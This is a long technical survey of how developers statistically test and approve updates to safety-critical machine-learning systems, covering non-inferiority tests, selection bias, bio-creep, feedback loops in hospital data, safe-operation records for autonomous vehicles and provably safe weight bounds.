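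When a condition is rare, sensitivity can fall sharply even if overall accuracy barely changes. Suppose 1 in 100 people screened has cancer and the models disagree on 0.5% of people. Overall accuracy can change by at most half a percentage point, but if every disagreement is a newly missed cancer, sensitivity falls by 50 percentage points. The developers can guard against this by giving missed cancers much more weight than false alarms. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, ρ has to be 100 times smaller before the update can pass without labels.

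### Choosing the best of many candidates

Everything so far assumes that the developers test one candidate, but software can train a hundred overnight. Suppose all hundred are as good as the current model, and their measured scores have independent chance errors of about one point. The best of them will appear about 2.5 points better than the current model, purely by chance. If the developers choose it for that score and then report the same score as evidence, they will overstate how good it is, an error statisticians call selection bias or the winner's curse.

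Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Each had its own non-inferiority test at the 5% level, and the developers could release any candidate that passed. They released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Testing more candidates makes release easier because only one has to pass, whereas testing more subgroups makes it harder because every test has to pass.

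There are three ways to restore the 5% limit:

- Choose one candidate using development data, then test it once on separate cases.
- Divide the 5% among the candidates, so that each of 100 has to pass at the 0.05% level. In the simulation, this cut harmful releases to 3.0%.
- Fix the order of testing in advance and stop at the first failure.

If the candidate fails, the developers cannot adjust it and retest it on the same cases, because they would then be fitting it to the test. They need new cases or a plan for repeated testing written beforehand.

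The simulation exaggerates the usual bias because chance affected each candidate's score independently. Real candidates take the same test and often make the same mistakes, so much of the chance error cancels out when they are compared. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the bias in software that searches automatically for a good model. Choosing on the test data inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, compared with a theoretical upper limit of 1.30, and the bias grew as the search tried more candidates.

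Small test sets make overestimates of an update's gain much larger. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best of four versions. For changes accepted in the first round, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 test questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256.

A better test doesn't solve this if the developers still choose the candidate and test it on the same cases. *PACE* (2026) proposes a test that stays valid however often anyone checks it. As Hu and Tang describe it, the test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the candidate each time exactly one of the two models is right. The developers accept the candidate if the stake ever reaches 20, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of happening if the candidate is no better. That guarantee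 holds only for one fixed candidate tested on fresh cases. Betting half the stake each time is also too much when the improvement is small. In the cancer example, the candidate wins 60% of the bets, but this test would accept it less than half the time.

### BRIDGE

Reserving separate cases for the final test is the simplest protection against selection bias, but it uses up scarce labels. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describes a gate that uses the same labelled cases for both jobs without letting any case judge a candidate that it helped to choose. The standard version works like this:

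1. Train the component models on 630 cases and divide 1,800 others into three parts of 600.
2. Choose the best of 173 candidates on two of the parts, and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat this until each part has served once as the judge.
3. Pool the three sets of results and resample them 20,000 times, to estimate how much the measured gain could vary by chance.
4. Accept an update only if the gain exceeds 0.005 in at least 95% of the resamples.
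5. Choose again using all 1,800 cases, and install that candidate.

The version installed in the last step may differ from all three versions that the gate evaluated, so the gate gives no formal guarantee about it. Sunaryono therefore checked every installed version on locked data that was not used in the decision. An update counted as a false improvement if it performed the same as or worse than the current model on that data, so some false improvements were useless but not harmful.

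| Data | False improvements when any measured gain is accepted | False improvements with BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new data sets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting data sets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further data sets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Most of the risk came from small gains. When the simple rule accepted a measured gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% of those updates were false improvements, depending on the collection. Above two points, the share was 0% to 4%. Reviewers can use this finding without installing BRIDGE. On test sets of about this size, a reported gain of 0.3 points is almost no evidence of a real improvement.

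Separating choice from judgement mattered less than Sunaryono had predicted. On the 11 new data sets, separation alone reduced false improvements from 19.1% to 10.8%, while the resampling requirement alone reduced them to 7.0%. Without separation, resampling and the 0.005 margin together reduced them to 2.7%, and all three safeguards reduced them to 1.1%. Reserving some cases for a final test gave 1.3% or 3.2%, depending on how many were reserved, but BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as that method across the four main collections.

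BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. It accepted only 34% to 80% of the updates that the simple rule accepted and that truly improved by more than the margin.

BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates across the 12 clinical tasks, which included predicting kidney disease, stroke and heart disease from existing records, and none was a false improvement. This result is weaker than it looks because the tasks came from only six sources, and all the false improvements under the simple rule came from two of them, both US health surveys. When the results were counted by source, the difference between the rules was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks with a different measure had also failed one of the study's own criteria.

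The accepted clinical updates raised the number of patients flagged per 1,000 from 98 to 386, adding about 91 correct flags and 197 false ones. In the measure used, one correct flag offset four false ones, so the updates scored a large gain. Much of that gain probably came from moving the alarm threshold, because the current model flagged patients only above a 50% risk, while the measure was based on acting at a 20% risk. A clinic without the staff to see four times as many patients would consider the update a failure, so someone has to add workload to the acceptance criteria before the test is run.

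BRIDGE does not test each subgroup separately, and it has been evaluated on tabular data, not scans or video. In a safety-critical product, it would suit the earlier step of choosing a candidate update. Developers would still need to test that candidate for non-inferiority in every subgroup, using separate cases.

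## Repeated updates and gradual decline

A non-inferiority test limits the harm that one update can do. A product in service for ten years may go through dozens of updates, and together they can do serious damage even if developers test each one correctly.

The screening programme that sees 5,000 cancers a year allows each update to lose up to two points of sensitivity. If the manufacturer installs ten updates, each truly one point less sensitive than the version it replaces, nearly all of them will pass with enough test cases, and correctly so, because one point is within the tolerance. But sensitivity falls from, say, 95% to 85%, and the programme misses 500 more cancers a year than it did at the start, when the tolerance had seemed to allow at most 100.

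Every test result in that example was correct, but test errors also accumulate. Suppose software submits twenty candidates, each worse than the current model by exactly the tolerance, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A candidate that passes becomes the current model, so later candidates face a lower standard.

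Larger test sets make candidates well beyond the tolerance less likely to pass. But they also make the steady decline in the first example more likely, because a candidate that is one point worse passes a two-point tolerance more reliably.

### Approvals as a sequence of tests

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be non-inferior to the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in simulated medical software. At each step, a manufacturer proposes a new model, and an automatic rule accepts or rejects it using data from new patients. A new model is acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) falls by more than five points and at least one of them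 improves.

Requiring an improvement with each update does not prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance over repeated updates. In one simulation, a manufacturer proposes a model that loses 2.5 points on the first measure and gains 1.25 on the second, then a model that gains 1.25 on the first and loses 2.5 on the second. Each model is acceptable compared with the version before it, but every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points.

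The strictest rules in the study compare a candidate with every version accepted so far, starting with the oldest, and stop at the first failure. As with subgroups, these extra comparisons need no statistical correction because the candidate has to pass them all. One of these rules also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive steps below 0.2. Each candidate's tests use up part of that allowance, and that part becomes available again once the tests are more than 15 steps old. If the allowance is shared equally, each candidate has about a 1.3% chance of wrongly passing, compared with 5% under the simpler rules.

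The table gives average sensitivities over 50 runs.

| Rule | Candidates slowly get worse: final sensitivity | Candidates improve, then rise and fall: final sensitivity | Candidates learn from growing data: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Accept everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
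| Compare with the latest only | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with all accepted versions, within an error allowance | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, sensitivity fell by about seven points, and specificity by a similar amount, under the rule that compared candidates only with the latest version. In the second, the rule that compared them only with the original did badly because the original was so poor that almost anything could pass. It accepted about 43 versions, many of them worse than the one they replaced. The strict rule did well in both simulations, so a manufacturer that cannot predict how its candidates will behave has good reason to use more than one comparison.

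### What strict control costs

The last column shows the disadvantage of the strict rule when more data kept making the candidates better. The strict rule averaged 82.5% sensitivity, against 92.2% for accepting every candidate. It used only about three versions, including the original, while the rule that accepted everything used 39. All the rules that allowed updates ended at about 95% or 96%, so the strict rule only delayed the improvement, but patients seen during the delay got a worse model.

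In another simulation, each candidate improved both measures by four points over the latest accepted version. Average sensitivity was 75.3% under the strict rule, 77.1% when candidates were compared only with the latest version, and 79.0% when every candidate was accepted. Feng and colleagues also tried a rule that increases the error allowance whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark, but it raised the average only to 75.7%.

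The strict rule's guarantee covers 15 steps at a time, so over 100 steps it could still permit one or two bad approvals on average. An infinite window would close that gap, but the rule's allowance would run down without being replenished, until hardly any candidate could pass. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that experts thoroughly re-examine the product every couple of years, while the automatic rule handles updates in between. Their review would manually check the whole series of updates, which is a better use of scarce reviewers than a hurried look at every monthly update.

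### Combining an error budget with older comparisons

A manufacturer can also set one error budget for the product's whole life. With twenty planned updates and a total budget of 5%, each test gets 0.25%. The chance that any harmful candidate passes is then at most 5%, instead of 64%.

If the number of updates is unknown, each update can get a smaller share than the last. Balachandran suggests making the share of update number k proportional to 1/k². With a total of 5%, the first update gets 3.04%, the second 0.76%, the tenth 0.03% and the twentieth 0.008%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the series runs. Later tests need more labels, but the number grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the share, so the twentieth update would need roughly 2.7 times as many as the first.

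This schedule limits the chance that any single update loses more than its tolerance. Balachandran writes that it rules out bio-creep, which is true only in that narrow sense. Smaller losses can still add up, as in the screening example, where every update stayed within its tolerance but the programme lost ten points overall.

Dividing the tolerance among updates as well is one way to stop small permitted losses from adding up. If ten updates may lose two points in total, each may lose 0.2. But a tolerance ten times smaller needs about 100 times as many test cases, which few manufacturers could collect. It takes far less work to run the original model on the same cases and apply the two-point tolerance to that comparison too. In the screening example, the third update would put the candidate three points below the original, so it would fail a large enough test.

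Comparing each update with the original model requires the manufacturer to keep that model and the software that prepares its inputs in working order. The original may also become too low a standard. If drift has cut its sensitivity on today's patients from 95% to 80%, a candidate at 79% would pass a test that allows a small drop. A fixed minimum, such as 93% on current cases, would prevent this, as would a comparison with the best version accepted so far.

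### When conditions keep changing

These simulations mostly assume that the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues also tested the strict rule on candidates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times, as might happen with a model that suited only winter patients. The rule sometimes accepted a candidate during one of those times. Sensitivity over the whole period averaged 68.7% under the rule, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated.

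A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), addresses this problem by running several approval rules side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and shifting weight towards those that have performed well. After each batch of labelled cases, the software multiplies each rule's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where the loss measures the errors of the models that rule would have used, and rescales the weights to sum to one. In the simulations, λ averaged 1.6. At that value, if two rules start with equal weights and one has a loss 0.2 higher in every batch, it will have about a fifth of the other's weight after five batches.

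The system can also abstain, giving no prediction and taking a fixed loss. This makes it possible to prove a limit on the average loss if conditions change by no more than a known amount between batches. The limit can be loose, and with the settings in the simulations it allowed an average loss 60% above the loss from abstaining.

In four simulations of 50 steps each, the version with twelve rules matched or beat the best of the fixed rules it was compared with. Feng then replayed ten years of records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, retraining a model every quarter to predict deaths in hospital. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Accepting every new version, the least cautious rule, did best, with an average loss of 0.075, though nobody could have known that in advance. The weighted system averaged about 0.08. The dates in the records had been randomly shifted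 to protect patients' privacy, which smoothed out some of the drift.

Abstaining suits a risk score because a ward can work without one for a while. It would be a poor safeguard for a car's pedestrian detector unless the car could slow down or hand over control safely. The system also blends the outputs of several versions and changes the blend over time, which would make it hard to tell users which model they are using.

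### How a test set wears out

All these methods assume suitable test data for every update. Labelled cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse the same set, and the results then influence development. If version 7 passes and version 8 fails, the developers will probably make version 9 more like version 7. After enough rounds, they have fitted the model to the quirks of those cases, even if nobody trained on them.

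*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who deliberately overfits a model to reused test data. The original model was already the best possible, so every change was harmful. The developer made 50 changes to the weights of irrelevant variables and tested each on the same 100 cases. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. With each test at the 10% significance level, at least one harmful change passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests appeared to show that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

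Part of that 75% comes from running so many tests. But the developer received only "approved" or "not approved" each time, so hiding the detailed scores is not enough protection by itself.

Hiding them does make a correction possible. If each answer is yes or no, 15 tests can lead a developer down a limited number of paths, with 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests along them. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among all of these gives valid results, but each test gets only about three chances in a million of a false pass, so many good updates fail. Feng and colleagues reduce this waste in three ways:

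- When a candidate passes, its share of the budget moves to the tests that follow.
- The calculation allows for the fact that successive versions are similar, so their errors tend to coincide.
- The developer writes down in advance how a series of hypothetical updates would be trained. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the smaller the correction.

In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 attempts, dividing the budget equally led to two approved updates on average. Moving the budget along raised this to 4.5, allowing for similarity to 5, and using a written plan to 5.5. The final AUROC was 0.75 with equal division and 0.80 with the written plan. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, when tested on predicting dangerously low blood pressure in real intensive-care records.

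Automatic retraining has an advantage because it follows a written plan. The software doesn't react to test results unless someone programs it to, whereas engineers can hardly avoid doing so. If people steer development, a separate group can hold the test cases and report only whether each candidate passed. The engineers would then have to investigate failures on other data.

### Fresh cases and moving comparisons

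Using new test cases for every update avoids the leak caused by reusing old ones, but makes results from different years hard to compare. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of changing the model and changing the test set by running old and new models on both old and new test sets.

Suppose the current model scored 90% on last year's cases and scores 84% on this year's, while the candidate scores 89% on this year's. This year's cases are six points harder for the current model, a difference the paper calls "potential". The candidate scores five points higher than the current model on the same cases, a difference the paper calls "learning". Comparing the current model's 90% with the candidate's 89% shows only learning minus potential, a decline of one point.

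A third measure, "retention", is the candidate's weighted average score on earlier test sets. With the paper's settings, each set counts about 61% as much as the next newer one. Low retention matters if the hospital still sees patients like those in the earlier sets. For example, a candidate could do well on this year's cases, most of them from a new scanner, but fail on cases from the old scanner that some wards still use.

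Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on X-ray classifiers, with 300 test patients at each of five stages and 25 repetitions. In one experiment, they updated only the model's last layer after the first version. Performance fell as a new population arrived, but retention stayed steady, which showed that the model was failing to learn rather than forgetting earlier cases. In another experiment, where the population changed faster, the best overall score came at a stage with an easier test set. With an update gate based only on that score, the model would have received credit for an improvement that came largely from the patients.

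### When a warning changes the outcome

Fresh data can be misleading, and no error budget corrects for this. When a warning leads staff to treat a patient in time to prevent an emergency, the hospital's records show a warning with no emergency after it, which looks the same as a false alarm.

The ward monitor from the earlier example caught 160 of 200 emergencies and raised 490 false alarms. Suppose staff now act on every alarm and prevent half of those 160 emergencies. The records would then contain 120 emergencies, of which the monitor flagged 80, so its sensitivity would appear to fall from 80% to 67%. The share of alarms followed by an emergency would fall from 25% to 12%. If staff prevented all 160, the records would contain only the 40 emergencies the monitor missed, and its sensitivity would appear to be 0%.

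*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation of this effect on a published model based on hospital records. The researchers took patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, marked some as treated, and changed some of their bad outcomes to good ones. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC dropped significantly, although the model had not changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that worse discrimination after deployment may be a sign that the model is helping. Software that retrains whenever measured accuracy falls could therefore start replacing a model because its predictions led to effective treatment.

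Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs would deteriorate without treatment. The current model warns staff about them, and treatment prevents four in five of the emergencies, so the records show only 6% deteriorating. A model retrained on those records estimates their risk at 6%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, these patients no longer trigger it, and 30% deteriorate again unless staff notice the danger themselves. The next retraining might restore the alarm, and the one after that might remove it again.

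The update gate would probably accept the bad candidate, because its estimate of 6% matches the recorded outcomes of recent patients, while the current model's 30% looks five times too high. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this kind of replacement "naive". It also notes that developers want the most recent data because of drift, but the existing score has altered those data.

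SPARRA is a score that estimates people's risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland. When researchers were developing version 4, family doctors could already see version 3 scores and might act on them, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites research in which retraining on the full history worked better under feedback loops than updating on recent data alone. Older data reduce the error but don't remove it. If half the cases in the example came from before the alarm existed, the model would learn a risk of 18%, which is still too low to trigger the alarm.

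*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* discusses three kinds of remedy: more complex models that account for the interventions, controlled interventions, and a hold-out set. A hold-out set is a group of patients whose care the score does not influence, so their outcomes show what happens without it. Withholding the score may be acceptable if it is used to offer extra check-ups, but is much harder to justify for a sepsis alarm that probably saves lives. The group also has to be large, because if 2% of patient-days include an emergency, 1,000 patient-days yield only about 20 emergencies to learn from.

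At a minimum, the manufacturer should record which patients triggered a warning and what staff did next. Without that record, neither software nor a reviewer can distinguish a false alarm from an emergency that staff prevented.

### Choosing how often to update

Every update could make the model worse, so a manufacturer should not update more often than the benefit justifies. In the six-year hospital simulation by Williams and colleagues, AUROC averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. The quarterly schedule doubled the number of updates without improving average AUROC.

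Some systems update only when something changes. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that help control a machine, including a simulated metal printer. The software checks for signs that the relationship between inputs and outputs has shifted, adjusts a small part of the model, and installs the result only after a statistical test of whether its predictions have improved. This avoids needless updates, but a long series of triggered updates still needs an error budget.

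*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* plans the whole schedule in advance, keeping the expected number of harmful updates within its budget, ε. The method has four steps:

1. Replay past data many times, training a candidate at each possible update time.
2. For every pair of times, estimate how valuable the earlier version would be if it stayed in use until the later time, and how often the later version turns out worse.
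3. Treat each possible schedule as a path through these times, adding up the value and the risk along it.
4. Use dynamic programming, which builds the best long path from the best shorter ones, to find the most valuable path within the budget.

For example, three updates with risks of 3%, 2% and 1% have a total risk of 6%, which exceeds a budget of 5%. Cancelling the second update also changes the risk of the third, which then replaces an older version, so the total does not simply fall by 2 percentage points. The software therefore has to evaluate whole schedules.

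In the paper's mathematical analysis, the best waiting time is roughly proportional to (σ/μ)² × ln(T/ε), where μ is how fast the candidates improve, σ is how much that improvement varies by chance, and T is the number of periods. Doubling σ therefore roughly quadruples the wait. If learning is slow and noisy enough, no update fits the budget.

The tests used 400 simulated training sequences in each of three settings and 500 sequences resampled from a large stroke trial. In the simulated setting with the clearest improvement and a budget of 0.01, the schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. A simpler method that gave every update the same share of the risk was never more than six percentage points behind the full method, so most of the benefit seems to come from flexible timing, and a manufacturer could start with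 the simpler version.

These results depend on estimated risks, so a schedule that meets the budget on past data may exceed it in use. The budget also counts harmful updates without weighting them by severity, so an update that loses 0.1 points counts the same as one that loses 10.

The method's assumptions are a bigger obstacle in safety-critical work. It assumes that the population stays the same, that candidate models improve on average, and that the deployed model does not affect the data used to train later ones. Drift, the most common reason to update, violates the first assumption. A successful alarm violates the third assumption, because the schedule would be based on outcomes that earlier versions had already changed.

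## Rare failures, proofs and the old version's safety record

The tests described so far compare two models on collected cases. They suit failures common enough to appear among those cases, such as missed tumours. Fatal crashes of a self-driving car are far rarer, so a manufacturer may ask whether it can check an update for every input the model could receive.

Testing can't cover every possible input. Even a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, a number nearly 1,900 digits long. A manufacturer can still run the new version for long enough to show that failures are rare, or prove mathematically that a whole range of possible models meets a requirement. Both take a lot of work, so it matters how much of the evidence about the old version still holds after an update.

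### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability, p, on every trial, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

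After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 trials without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials alone cannot show that.

Human drivers in the US have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour (Strigini, 2021).

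That would only match the average human driver, and the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Showing that a car is ten times safer would take ten times as many miles. A single death during the test would raise the total from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that some tests would take hundreds of billions of miles, and they conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

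Aviation has an even stricter target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years to demonstrate this. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, explain that Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the developers followed good practice, instead of requiring a statistical demonstration that design faults, such as software errors, are this rare.

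Developers can count events that are more common than deaths, such as near misses, but they then have to show how these relate to deaths. An update may change that relationship. For example, gentler braking in traffic could halve near misses without preventing any of the rare high-speed crashes.

The rule is also valid only if the trials are independent. A car that circles the same block 10,000 times in good weather provides much less evidence than 10,000 varied journeys. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor who allows for dependence between trials and makes worst-case assumptions may have to become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate.

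### Why an update resets the count

The 275 million miles would be evidence about one version of the car's software. An update changes the failure rate, and we can't tell from the old miles whether it went up or down.

If the fleet of 100 cars received an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on each version's death rate would be about one death per 600,000 miles, roughly 150 times the human rate.

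A larger fleet of 10,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But every car would be in traffic running a version whose safety nobody had established, which defeats the purpose of testing it first.

However, discarding the old version's safety record after every update wastes evidence. If a car has driven safely for years and its maker then adds a second, independent emergency brake, most people would agree that the car's record is some evidence about the new version's safety. It is harder to work out how much that record should count.

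### How far a safe record extends into the future

Bayesian statistics combines new evidence with what people believed beforehand. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. This is a strong assumption to make before the cars have driven those miles.

They therefore estimate how likely the system is to get through a limited period without an accident, which is an easier question to answer. Their method needs only one prior belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. For the case where it does have one, they assume the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

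Suppose an assessor is 92% sure that a driverless truck in a mine has no dangerous fault. The trucks have worked for a year without an accident, and the operator wants to run the same number for five more years. A fault that causes frequent accidents would probably have shown itself already, while an extremely rare one would probably stay hidden for the next five years too. The worst case lies between these. If x is the chance that trucks with a fault would get through one year safely, the chance of an accident in the next five years is

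0.08 × (x − x⁶) / (0.92 + 0.08x).

The term x⁶ is the chance that trucks with a fault would go all six years without an accident. The formula peaks at 4.8%, when x is about 0.7. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the next five years will pass without an accident. Bishop and colleagues call this period the confidence horizon.

| Future operation, compared with past operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence of no accident |
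|---|---|
| Half as much | 72% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 10 times as much | 93% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

In the last row, the past operation adds almost nothing, and the prediction rests on what the assessor believed at the start.

A record of safe operation supports confidence for a shorter time if the fleet is growing, because more trucks get through the same amount of future operation sooner. With trucks joining at a steady rate, one year of safe operation supports only about another 1.45 years. Each further safe period extends that time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification similarly. About a thousand test flights cannot justify confidence in the 100 million to 1 billion flights an aircraft type might make in its lifetime, but they can justify confidence in the first six months with a few aircraft.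 Safe operation in those months then supports confidence in the next six.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of an accident is the same on every trip, and future trips resemble past ones. A summer of safe driving is poor evidence about winter.
- Somebody can justify the prior belief. Bishop and colleagues think a high chance of having no dangerous fault is plausible for a very simple safety monitor, but not for a complex driving system that relies on machine learning. For that, an assessor can assume a very low failure rate in place of zero, but then needs further evidence to predict anything better than that rate.
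- No accident has happened yet. Even one would completely undermine the prediction.
- Neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes.

Updates violate the last assumption. Bishop and colleagues say the old record can still count if the manufacturer convincingly shows that the change does not reduce safety. Counting the old version's safe operation as the new version's would then only make the assessment too pessimistic.

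### When a new version can use the old record

A manufacturer can rarely be certain that an update is at least as safe as the old version. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) worked out what follows if the manufacturer is, say, 95% sure. They require "unconditional improvement", which means the 95% applies however safe the old version turns out to be.

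Under that condition, a long safe record for the old version raises confidence in the new one, but only up to a limit. Suppose an assessor starts out 80% sure that the new version meets its target and 95% sure that the update did no harm. The old version's safe miles, however many there are, can raise the 80% to at most 95%. Any further increase has to come from testing the new version.

An assessor may hold only the weaker belief that products from a new design process are usually safer than products from the old one. Strangely, a very long failure-free record for the old version can then reduce confidence in the new one, because the new version is less likely to match an extraordinarily safe predecessor. In one of the paper's examples, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has completed about 500 million trials without failure, then starts to fall.

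Adding an independent safety monitor is an example of unconditional improvement. If the monitor can only make the system take a safe action, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Retraining a model doesn't ensure this, because it can introduce negative flips, which are cases the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

For a retrained model, the manufacturer would have to rely on something else, such as its record with similar updates. If none of its last 20 updates had reduced safety, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of such updates do. This estimate assumes the manufacturer could tell whether each update had made rare accidents more common, which it could not measure.

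The safe record may also provide little evidence when the model stays the same but its operating conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their numerical example, 1,000 safe winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car also has 200 safe summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence that it meets its summer target from 84.4% to 89.9%. They leave software updates to future work.

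### Keeping the untouched parts of a safety case

A safety case contains much more than a record of safe operation, and some parts may remain valid after an update. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues propose keeping those parts and redoing the rest in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). They work at the University of York, where researchers had already developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine learning component.

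Transfer assurance has its own three stages. During initial development, engineers build the model and its safety case, and look for assumptions that could later become false. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, they add a monitor that raises an alert when a child speaks.

After an alert, or when developers want to improve the model, people analyse which parts of the safety case the change affects. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to do this, because it takes judgement and an understanding of why each monitor exists. The solution may be to restrict where the system operates rather than change the model.

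If the model needs retraining, engineers choose a method that limits how much of the safety case they have to redo. They may use transfer learning, which keeps large parts of a network fixed and retrains the rest on new data. They then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

The table applies this to an invented example, a warehouse robot whose obstacle detector has to recognise a new type of forklift.

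| AMLAS stage | What engineers might do after the update |
|---|---|
| Scope | Keep it if the robot does the same job in the same places |
| Safety requirements | Add requirements for the new forklift |
| Data | Keep the evidence about old images, and check the new images and labels |
| Model training | Justify the retrained layers |
| Model testing | Repeat the tests for old and new obstacles |
| Deployment | Check speed, connections and monitors on the robot |

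Retraining even the last layer on forklifts can change how the network classifies people, so the tests have to cover the old obstacles too. The method is more likely to save work on hazards, requirements and data than on testing the model.

Picardi and colleagues describe a concept but do not test it on a real update. They say they have no strategy yet for assuring only part of a model that developers train in steps.

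### Proving an update safe in advance

A different approach is to prove, before training starts, that no permitted update can break a requirement. *Provably Safe Model Updates* does this by limiting how far training can move the model's weights.

The limits form a "locally invariant domain", a connected region of weight settings that includes the current model and in which every setting meets the requirement. The requirement is that the model's expected error is no higher than a maximum the developers choose, for example 10%.

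In the simplest version, the region is a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. Take a tiny obstacle detector that calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and brakes if the result is at least 1. Its current weights are w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = −0.5. Suppose the box allows w₁ to range from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ from −0.6 to −0.4. For an obstacle with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the lowest possible result is

0.9 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.2.

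Every model in the box therefore brakes for this obstacle. If the lower limit for w₁ were 0.7, the lowest result would be 0.8, and some models in the box would not brake.

In a larger network, software passes the lowest and highest possible values through one layer at a time. This method, called interval bound propagation, takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. If the answers to 950 of 1,000 test cases stay correct throughout the box, every model in the box scores at least 95% on those 1,000 cases.

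The developers then allow for chance in the choice of test cases. For 95% confidence, they use a standard bound and subtract √(ln 20 / (2N)) from the test result, where N is the number of test cases, all kept separate from training. With 1,000 cases, they would subtract 3.9 percentage points, so a result of 95% would become a guarantee of 91.1% for new cases from the same source. With 10,000 cases, they would subtract only 1.2 points.

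### Finding the box and training inside it

A larger box gives training more freedom, so the software looks for the largest one that still meets the requirement. It works with the quantity

size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case error),

where λ sets how heavily to penalise a box that breaks the limit. The software alternates between adjusting the box to raise this quantity and adjusting λ. If the worst-case error exceeds δ, λ rises and the box shrinks. Otherwise λ falls and the box can grow. The search uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, so the software checks the final box again with the real measure.

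In the paper's experiments, boxes found early in the search often left more room to learn the next task than the larger boxes found later, because the extra size mainly gave more freedom to weights that hardly affected the output. The software therefore saves several boxes during the search.

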